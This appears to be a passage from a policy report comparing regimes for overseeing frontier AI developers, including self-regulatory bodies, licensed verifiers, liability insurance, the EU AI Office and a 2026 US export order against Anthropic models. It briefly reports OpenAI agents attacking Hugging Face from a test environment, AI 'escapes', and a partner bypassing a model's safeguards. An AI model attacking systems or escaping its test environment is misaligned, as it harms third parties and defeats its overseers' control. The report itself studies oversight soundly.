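Thomas argues that a fraudster like Madoff can hide among thousands of brokers, whereas a regulator could watch a dozen AI developers closely. The review only partly supports this. Examiners visited Madoff's firm repeatedly and had many warnings about Stanford, but they lacked independent data and, in Stanford's case, doubted their own authority. An AI body would make a similar mistake if it tested only the models that developers submitted for release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, before any release. Thomas's July design,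 however, covers models that developers use only internally.

### A dozen powerful members

An older scandal better illustrates the danger in a small industry. In 1994 it emerged that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were avoiding price quotes in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at their customers' expense. The dealers' own association, FINRA's predecessor, was supposed to police them. The SEC responded by requiring more diverse governing boards, with seats reserved for the public.

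Public seats help less if the people in them think like the industry. PIABA, an association of investors' lawyers, complained in its *FINRA Governance Review* that many public governors had spent long careers in the securities business. Current public governors include a former finance chief of the brokerage Piper Sandler, although two others used to run the SEC's trading division. On FINRA's board of 23, the ten industry governors need only two more votes for a majority. In Thomas's July design, a new independent governor would need the support of most industry governors as well as most independent ones. Thomas wants governors the industry respects, but this rule would also let developers keep out a strict one.

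The larger difficulty is punishing members. FINRA expelled one firm in 2025, and that firm's customers could choose from thousands of other brokers. If an AI body suspended the main model of one of its dozen members, businesses and government agencies might lose a service they relied on. The member could also use its fees as leverage. If all members paid equal fees, each of twelve developers would supply about 8% of the AI body's income, while each of FINRA's 3,200 firms would supply about 0.03% of FINRA's. Thomas's levy on compute providers would weaken that leverage, but it would not make a large developer any easier to suspend.

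Even FINRA may be too gentle with its largest members. Its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said that some big brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply, Kahn reported. FINRA and its predecessors expelled an average of 21 firms a year from 2004 to 2008. Expulsions have since dropped to one, and membership has fallen by about a third, which explains little of the drop. But the fines and other payments that FINRA ordered rose 77% in 2025, to $154 million, according to an analysis reported by ThinkAdvisor (2026). These totals cannot show whether brokers behave better than they used to or FINRA has become more lenient.

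In his July article, Thomas answers that members want their rivals scrutinised, so some developer will always favour enforcing a given rule. Rivalry could plausibly produce complaints and tip-offs, but twelve companies that meet constantly can also learn to go easy on one another, since each may be the next to face a penalty. EU governments had the same temptation when they judged one another's budgets, as a later section shows. Professional enforcement staff would reduce the risk, as long as the board did not overrule them.

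### Peer inspection in the nuclear industry

The US nuclear industry has run a small self-regulatory body for decades. Power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. No law required them to. INPO had 27 members when it appeared in an older edition of the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the industry's public regulator.)

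INPO evaluates each US plant every two years, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Its teams include experienced operators from other companies. They compare the plant with INPO's standards, give it a confidential numerical grade, brief its chief executive and follow up on any problems. Members also help one another between inspections. Once, an expert from Exelon spent a week at River Bend, a plant run by its competitor Entergy, which adopted his suggestions.

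INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant, but its grades still matter because chief executives care about their standing with their peers and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. The blogger Devanney argues that insurance matters most. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, nuclear companies effectively insure one another against a major accident, so each has a financial reason to care how the others run their reactors. A plant outside INPO would also find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

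INPO is backed by the NRC, which licenses plants and can order them to shut down. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said the body would have to supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

The industry's results have improved greatly since the 1980s, when a typical reactor produced about 63% of its maximum output in a year and shut down automatically about seven times. By the time World Nuclear News published *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, output had risen to around 91% and the average reactor had no automatic shutdowns. The article drew on James Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, who had an interest in reporting success. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from INPO's work, the NRC's work, or operators' growing experience.

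INPO shows that a few large companies can inspect one another seriously for decades. But a nuclear plant that avoids emergency shutdowns sells more electricity, while an AI developer that waits for safeguards may lose sales to a faster rival. No law makes AI developers pay for one another's accidents, so each has less to lose from a competitor's carelessness than a nuclear company does.

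## Third view: licensed private verifiers or insurers enforce

In the third view, outsiders enforce the limits instead of an industry regulator with developers on its board. The government either licenses private organisations to check developers or requires developers to buy insurance. The insurer then checks them because it will have to pay if something goes wrong.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on law and AI, developed the idea of "regulatory markets" with co-authors including Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic. In their proposal, the government chooses an outcome, such as a maximum chance that a model helps someone kill large numbers of people. It then licenses several private regulators, and every developer has to buy oversight from one of them. The regulators compete to find the best way to achieve that outcome.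 One might test each model before release, while another might keep staff at the developer all year. A government agency supervises the regulators and can take away their licences.

Supporters expect private regulators to understand the technology better than an agency would, and to update their methods without waiting for a legislature. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for such laws, argues that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with". Dean Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, gave some evidence of this in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He estimated that an expensive capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. He also pointed out that many compute thresholds would not have covered the first "reasoning" models, which were plainly among the most capable, because legislators designed the thresholds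 before such models existed.

Competition is supposed to keep the private regulators efficient, and the threat of losing a licence to keep them strict. That threat depends on the agency telling good regulators from bad ones by their results, which is difficult when the bad result is a rare catastrophe. If a regulator's clients together run a 1% chance of causing one each year, there is about a 90% chance that nothing happens in ten years, and in that case the regulator's record looks the same as that of one whose clients run no risk. The agency would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which requires much of the expertise it was assumed to lack.

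### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Ball's version is voluntary. A developer can ask a private body, authorised by the government, to certify that it meets a heightened standard of care. Certification protects the developer from tort claims (private lawsuits over harm) when a customer caused the harm by misusing its model. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply. The government could authorise any number of bodies, and losing authorisation would end a body's certification business.

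Certification would protect a developer from suits only when a customer had misused its system. No customer had misused OpenAI's agents when they attacked Hugging Face, so certification would not have shielded OpenAI from a suit by Hugging Face.

A developer that cares only about cost will join if

q × D > K

where q is the yearly chance that a court holds it liable for a customer's misuse, D is the damages, and K is the yearly cost of certification and of the extra safety work. With a 5% chance of paying $400 million, the shield is worth $20 million a year. That will pay for better monitoring of users, but it won't persuade a developer to delay a model that would earn $200 million in the meantime. A strict certifier therefore attracts fewer developers, and those furthest from meeting its standard have the most reason to stay away.

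American courts have also often been reluctant to hold a manufacturer liable for a customer's crime. If they treat AI developers the same way, q is small and the shield is worth little. The shield is worth more if courts are harsher on developers, but victims then lose more because of it, since many will be left with a claim against a criminal who has no money. Hadfield's compulsory version avoids this bargain because developers don't need a reward for joining.

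### The FRONTIER Act

Legislators have taken up both versions, as the three texts below show.

| | FRONTIER Act (federal) | California's SB 813 | Connecticut's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill in a House committee | Law, in effect from 1 January 2027 | Law; runs from July 2027 to June 2030 |
| Must developers use a verifier? | Yes, if very large | No | No |
| Who defines acceptable risk? | Congress | Nobody, in the statute | Each verifier, with the state's approval |
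| What does a good result buy? | Compliance with the act, but no shield from lawsuits | A court may take the audit into account | Evidence the developer can use in some private lawsuits |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to Hadfield's model. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January.

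The verification duty would cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and that, over the previous three years, took in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Each would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Developers in a lower tier, with $1 billion in AI spending, would need only a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. The verifier would have the harder job of judging whether the framework is good enough, which California's SB 53 does not assign to anyone.

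The process would run as follows:

1. The verifier examines the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, including models that the company uses only internally. At least every six months it reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot soften the report first.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier how it will respond to the recommendations.
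3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate.
4. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has at most 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can temporarily suspend the model.

A developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to report, but the bill sets no penalty for rejecting a recommendation. It tells the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and those rules might fill the gap. Without them, the verifier can monitor a developer and recommend changes but can't require them until a risk becomes imminent.

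The bill also sets an unusual standard for acceptable risk. A developer's precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A model might be expected to bring $300 billion in benefits but have a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, so on a plain reading the model passes, though many people would refuse that gamble. The standard also gives the verifier a great deal of discretion. Nobody can estimate the benefits or the risk with much confidence, so a verifier could accept weak safeguards on the basis of an optimistic forecast of benefits.

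If a model turns out not to meet the standard, the Under Secretary must revoke the licence of the verifier that approved it, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make. This rule is well designed because it rewards a verifier for putting its doubts in writing. But it may be difficult to use if only two or three verifiers can handle the largest developers, since revoking one licence could leave some developers with nobody to check them. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office report each year on whether the market has enough verifiers and how independent they are.

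The bill makes verifiers immune from claims over catastrophic risks unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some immunity, a small evaluation company might not take the work, because a single claim could bankrupt it. But a careless verifier would lose only its licence and future fees, however much damage its mistake allowed.

Daniel King, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers the bill the most promising federal proposal so far because it does not write technical standards into law. Developers would benefit from its limits on state regulation. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, independent verification and incident reporting, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets.

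### California and Connecticut

SB 813 began as a version of Ball's bargain. In March 2025 it offered civil immunity for harm caused by AI that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Later drafts, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), weakened that offer. One replaced the immunity with a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. Legislators later removed the presumption too.

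Governor Gavin Newsom signed a reduced version of the bill on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a class of state-designated verifiers but requires no developer to use one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit was performed to a state-identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The clause does not mention passing the audit, and Mondaq calls its exact meaning unclear. A developer could cite an audit as proof of care, and a plaintiff could presumably cite the same audit to show that the developer knew about a weakness.

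The act does not define acceptable risk. California's Government Operations Agency will write the criteria for verifiers, with advice from working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An executive order moved the deadline up to May 2027.

California may soon make verification compulsory. In November, four experts, including Hadfield, advised on a state report that recommended mandatory standards set by the state instead of the companies, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into tests, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The legislature has not yet acted. It returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier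 Becerra, has promised to follow through, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. The FRONTIER Act would block such a law, but Wiblin thinks Congress is unlikely to override the states soon.

Connecticut's experiment is smaller. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five verifiers. Each applicant proposes which risks it will cover, what level of each is acceptable, and how it will measure them. This is the most market-like of the three designs, and it could produce five incompatible definitions of safety, though the department can reject an applicant whose definition is too loose.

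A verified developer can show its certificate to a court when a private party sues over injury or property damage, but only for the risks that the certificate covers. The certificate has no effect in a case that the state brings. The developer loses the right to use it if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required. The condition about corrections gives a Connecticut verifier some leverage that the federal bill does not explicitly provide.

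The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 18 months after it starts. By then it should know how many developers volunteered and what the verifiers found, but it will have learned very little about whether verification prevents rare disasters. The legislature also told the department to run the pilot "within available appropriations", so it may have little money to supervise the verifiers.

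### Letting developers choose their verifier

All three texts allow a developer to choose its own verifier, and California's expressly allows the developer to pay it. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, objected in AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that a verifier that depends on developers for its income has a financial reason to be lenient. California forbids payments that depend on the result of an audit, but a developer that dislikes a result can still hire a different verifier the next year.

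People who do this work already notice the problem. Auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them, Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, which quotes him, also reports that the November recommendations asked the state to consider assigning auditors to companies itself. That would remove most of the pressure, along with much of the competition that regulatory markets rely on. (A later section covers experiments on what happens when somebody else chooses and pays the auditor.)

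The institute prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer also earns its income from the company it assesses, but it loses its own money if the assessment is too generous.

### How a premium could discipline a developer

Suppose the law makes a developer carry $1 billion of insurance, and its insurer estimates a 2% chance each year of paying the full amount. The expected loss is $20 million a year. After adding its costs and profit, the insurer might charge $30 million. If better security halved the risk, the premium would fall to $15 million, so the developer would save money as long as the security cost less than $15 million a year.

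An insurer can also refuse cover. Where insurance is compulsory, a developer that no insurer will cover has to stop operating, without any official deciding to punish it. This is a heavier sanction than any of the verifiers described above could impose.

Enforcement by insurers depends on liability law. A liability insurer pays only when its customer is legally responsible, so it has no reason to charge for harm that courts won't hold the developer liable for. Compulsory insurance therefore fits badly with Ball's proposal, because insurers don't have to worry about losses from lawsuits that a certificate blocks. A legislature that wants insurers to police misuse would need to make developers clearly liable for it.

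The policy's coverage limit matters just as much. Suppose the accident in the example would do $100 billion of damage. Halving the risk, from 2% to 1%, is then worth $1 billion a year to society, but the developer still saves only $15 million in premiums, because the insurer never pays more than $1 billion. The developer would reject a safeguard costing $50 million, even though it was worth 20 times its cost to society.

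### Losses too large to insure

Raising the limit would help up to a point, but insurers cannot promise more money than they have. A pandemic started with a model's help could cost trillions of dollars, as Covid-19 did. The developer could not pay the difference either. OpenAI's reported valuation of about $1.4 trillion is an estimate of its future profits, and much of it would vanish if OpenAI caused a disaster. A company can lose no more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to care whether a catastrophe costs twice or 50 times that amount.

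Insurers normally manage large risks by spreading them across many customers who are unlikely to suffer losses together. In AI, they would have only about a dozen developers to insure. One flaw in a widely used model could also harm thousands of businesses on the same day, and all of them might claim.

Nuclear power has faced the same problem. Each US plant site carries about $500 million in private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner contributes, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps the companies' liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide how to handle any further losses. Japan required the owner of the Fukushima plant to carry 120 billion yen of cover. The government has since put the cost of the 2011 accident at more than 20 trillion yen, over 160 times as much, and the state had to rescue the company.

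A law could make AI developers share one another's losses, as nuclear reactor owners do, which would give each developer a stake in its competitors' safety. But sharing would not cover losses larger than the whole industry could pay.

Insurance against hacking is a closer comparison, and its record is mixed. For years insurers competed for customers with low prices and short questionnaires. After ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, they charged more and began to require specific protections, such as a second login step and secure backups. They had learned from frequent losses which precautions worked.

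Cyber insurers have tried to avoid covering attacks that could hit many customers at once. The NotPetya attack of 2017, which Western governments blamed on Russia, caused about $10 billion of damage worldwide. Insurers of the drug company Merck refused to pay, arguing that their policies excluded acts of war. Merck won in the New Jersey courts and reached a settlement in 2024. By then Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, had told its members to exclude the most severe state-backed attacks from their standard cyber policies. AI insurers would probably try to exclude catastrophes too. They would then police only the smaller risks, but if the law forbade such exclusions, few insurers might be willing to sell policies.

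### What an insurer can see

An insurer can check who has access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), whether the company investigates incidents, and whether it follows its own framework. It can require access for inspectors as a condition of cover and threaten to cancel the policy if the developer lies, although cancelling after an accident would leave the victims unpaid. Compulsory car insurance laws often make the insurer pay injured third parties even when the driver misled it. The same rule for AI would give insurers a strong reason to inspect developers before they issue a policy.

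Estimating the chance of an unprecedented disaster is much harder. A car insurer has records of millions of accidents, while an AI insurer would have records of a few serious incidents and results from tests, and experts dispute how reliable those tests are. Models also change quickly. Ball noted in 2025 that developers adjusted their models' weights almost weekly, so a policy priced in January might cover a very different system by December.

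Insurers would probably hire the same evaluators that licensed verifiers would use, but those evaluators would answer to a client that loses money if their report is too optimistic. The developer would still choose the insurer, however, and the cheapest insurer might be the one that most underestimates the risk. An event with a 1% chance of happening each year will probably not happen within ten years, so that insurer could collect premiums for a long time before its mistake cost it anything, and the managers responsible might have left by then.

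The government could cover losses above the private limit and charge developers a fee. If the fee reflected each developer's risk, it would restore some of the incentive to reduce risk that is lost when a policy is capped. But to set the fee, officials would have to estimate how likely each developer is to cause a catastrophe, and the main argument for using private verifiers and insurers is that officials cannot do this well.

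## Fourth view: a public authority that can stop a model

Private verifiers still need government backing. Even under the FRONTIER Act, only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model. In the fourth view, a public authority should itself have the power to demand the evidence, judge it and stop the model. The EU has created such an authority, and although the United States has not, its government forced two models off the market in June 2026.

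### What only a state can do

A private evaluator sees only what the developer agrees to show it, and a developer that dislikes the questions can usually end the arrangement. A public authority can demand documents by law and punish a refusal. It can also bind all competitors at once, so developers don't have to fear a careless rival or risk an antitrust case by agreeing on limits among themselves.

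The power to stop a release matters most when nobody can repair the harm afterwards. For example, a developer cannot recall a model once thieves have copied its weights. Suppose a month's delay costs a developer and its customers $1 billion, and the extra testing would catch a flaw with a 1 in 500 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The delay prevents an expected loss of $2 billion, so it is worth the cost. If the chance were 1 in 5,000, the expected loss would be only $200 million, and the delay would cost more than it saved.

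Nobody can yet estimate such chances well enough to tell the two cases apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) therefore considers contested judgement calls unavoidable. He still wants governments to have the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

### The EU's steps towards a withdrawal

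The AI Office can increase the pressure on a developer gradually. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains the formal powers, which come after an informal first step:

1. The office discusses with the developer how it assesses and reduces risk. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these dialogues as the office's "first tool of choice".
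2. The office sends a formal request for information. A developer that fails to answer, or gives a misleading answer, can face a fine.
3. If the answers are not enough, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also do this after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of outside experts. The developer must give access to the model and, if asked, to its source code.
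4. If the office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to comply or to reduce the risk. In the most extreme case it can require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
5. The Commission can fine the developer, up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

The office may open a "structured dialogue" before the third and fourth steps. If the developer then offers to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case. EU competition officials settle many cases in a similar way. California's SB 53 also holds developers to promises they wrote themselves, but the Commission can refuse a weak promise.

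The AI Office is a department of the Commission, the EU's executive, and not an independent agency. This gives the EU a single enforcer, which is a clear advantage over how its data protection law is enforced. National authorities in 27 countries enforce that law, and critics have accused some of them of being slow and inconsistent.

The disadvantage is that the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, where most leading developers are headquartered. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Commissioners worried about tariffs could hold back an AI case even if the office's engineers thought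 it was strong.

The office is also small. In July it had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more, but the new posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a policy organisation, recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, told Soares that the office should focus on the few companies with the most capable models. A staff of this size could probably follow five developers closely, but not 30.

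### Four months of European enforcement

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office sent them to more than 30 companies, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026).

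The office soon turned to a more urgent subject, the summer's escapes. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, called a meeting of the Scientific Panel on 9 October. On 6 November the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen said both companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

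Her remark shows a limit of the fourth view. A law can force a developer to hand over what it knows, but not information it never collected. To get that information, the authority would first have to require better monitoring.

There is also a legal gap for models still in testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and some lawyers think the AI Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official answered that the office would not apply the rules during testing, but would once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which reports the exchange, expects this broad reading to lead to court cases. Even if the Commission wins, it would gain authority over such a model only after the escape it ought to prevent.

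In early December the Commission told Bloomberg that it had so far sent OpenAI and Anthropic only requests for information. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reports that Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open in December or January. There is no public sign that the office has used its new powers to order any developer to change or withdraw a model, or that the Commission has fined a developer.

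After four months of AI enforcement, it is too early to call the Commission timid. When the EU's Digital Services Act began to apply to large online platforms in 2023, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. Christoph argues that the early proceedings still made platforms take the law more seriously. Touzet expects the first three to six months of AI enforcement to set the tone for years, so the Commission has until about February to set it.

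### Aviation-style testing for AI

Dario Amodei has proposed giving the US government similar powers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he compared advanced models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if companies design them badly. His example of a regulator was the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft.

Amodei had previously argued for transparency laws instead. He thought that legislators who acted before the risks were clear would impose pointless duties and miss the real dangers. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, convinced him that the risks had arrived.

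Under his June proposal, developers would have to submit every model above a compute threshold to a qualified third party, which would test for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Either a government agency or licensed private organisations could do the testing, so the proposal leaves room for Hadfield's regulatory markets. The government would hold the power to block a model.

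Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further on 30 November and set out five principles for legislation:

1. Developers must assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release. They must also disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties must test and audit the models. The government can block a release, and also training or internal use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
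3. Developers must admit embedded evaluators, who have roughly the access of an employee.
4. Developers must wait before they use a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. The government can stop a developer from training or deploying a model that reaches a set level of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

By adding internal use, Amodei covered cases like the Hugging Face attack.

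The fourth principle, the most unusual, would make developers wait before using a new model to make its successor more capable. Developers already use their models to write code and prepare data for the next generation. If each generation speeds up work on the next, people may have too little time to understand one model before it helps to build another. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. With a 60-day wait, a developer that finished a model on 1 March could not use it in this way until 30 April, and researchers could study it in the meantime.

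This rule would be harder to enforce than a ban on release. A release is public, whereas an engineer can use a new model on a company server without anyone outside noticing. The enforcer would need continuous access to the developer's internal records. It would also have to distinguish safety research from capability research, although the same experiment often serves both.

Lifland estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model. He supports the idea but wants a longer wait. He would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates with China.

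Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, but some legislators disagree. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". thezvi makes a more practical criticism in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, which says that the major developers already test their models and that Amodei has not explained who would decide whether a risk assessment was good enough.

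Anthropic has begun to apply weaker versions of its own proposals. It postponed the start of its next model's main training run from November to January at the earliest, and it is trying out a 14-day wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). In Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues.

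Amodei also has a large financial interest in what Congress decides. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November, shortly before the second essay, as the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος noted in *Anthropic* (2026). A binding law would make rivals bear some of the costs that Anthropic already accepts voluntarily. Large developers can also afford testing more easily than a small company just reaching the threshold.

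Some of his positions would cost Anthropic money, however. He wants developers to remain liable for harm their carelessness causes, even when they follow the regulations, and he would let states pass stricter laws in most areas. A company that wanted regulation mainly for protection would probably ask for the opposite on both points. The proposed authority could also block Anthropic's models, as the Commerce Department did within days of the June essay.

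### Two models withdrawn by letter

Under the voluntary regime that President Trump ordered on 2 June 2026, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners.

Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Anthropic sold Fable to the general public and removed some safeguards for Mythos. Lutnick told the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

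Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds that Lutnick gave:

- A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.
- An export regulation lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

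Commerce sends such instructions in private "is-informed" letters, which take effect without public consultation. It has regularly used them to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

The legal argument is weakest on whether anyone had exported anything. When a user in Paris asks Fable a question, the answer goes to France but the model's weights stay on the company's servers. Between 2009 and 2014 the department published three opinions in which it treated remote use of software as something other than an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it. The regulation on military intelligence also applies to particular countries, whereas Lutnick's order covered foreigners from all countries.

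Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines an answer Commerce could give, that access to a model may eventually give away the technology. A foreign company can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own on the replies, a technique called distillation that Anthropic itself has warned about. But export rules do not treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. The essay concludes that the order's legal basis was "novel and uncertain". On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

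### Two accounts of the June order

The government says it acted reluctantly. According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and obtain something that worked as a cyber weapon. By this account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and it refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says the partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power.

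Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes almost all of this. The company said the technique had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private evaluators, and no tester had found a method that defeated the safeguards across a wide range of hacking tasks.

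Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary, so outsiders could not judge which account was more accurate. If the reports about Amazon are right, the government also relied on one company for its evidence against another.

The dispute ended quickly. On 26 June the department allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. A person at the company said it had also added a safeguard against the disputed technique. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

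The government obtained new commitments from a leading developer in under three weeks, while California's Attorney General took almost four months after the Hugging Face attack just to file a lawsuit. The episode supports the claim that a government can act fast enough to matter, but it doesn't show that the government acted against a serious danger.

### Licensing without published criteria

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that developers now need the government's permission to release a frontier model. OpenAI's experience supports that reading. On 26 June it limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. No law required it to agree, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor that refused a similar request.

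Applicants in a conventional licensing system can read its criteria. As of October, the Trump administration had still not released its framework for reviewing models, so the public did not know which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). Protect Democracy, a legal nonprofit, had sued in September to obtain information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). There may be good reasons to keep some tests secret, since a published list of hacking tasks could help attackers, but that would not justify secrecy about which models the rules cover or who decides.

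Secrecy also weakens the incentive to be safe. A developer can avoid a sanction by meeting a rule it knows. If the rule is secret, the developer has to guess what officials want, and its best protection may be to stay on good terms with them. Anthropic warned that if a single narrow bypass were enough reason to recall a model, no company could release one, because every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses. Under that standard, officials would have grounds to stop any model they chose.

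IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published a more charitable reading of the June order. In this reading, officials had a real safety concern and used the only legal tool immediately available, and the order focused on foreigners because of that tool. This is plausible, and it is also a reason to give officials a better legal tool.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Many people suspected a political motive in June because the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon designated it a "supply-chain risk", which stopped contractors from using its models in military work. The government then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and forbade defence contractors to do any business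 with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

In August a federal court in California ruled that these actions were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech and that the company had been denied a fair process beforehand. Techdirt reports that the court permanently blocked the actions.

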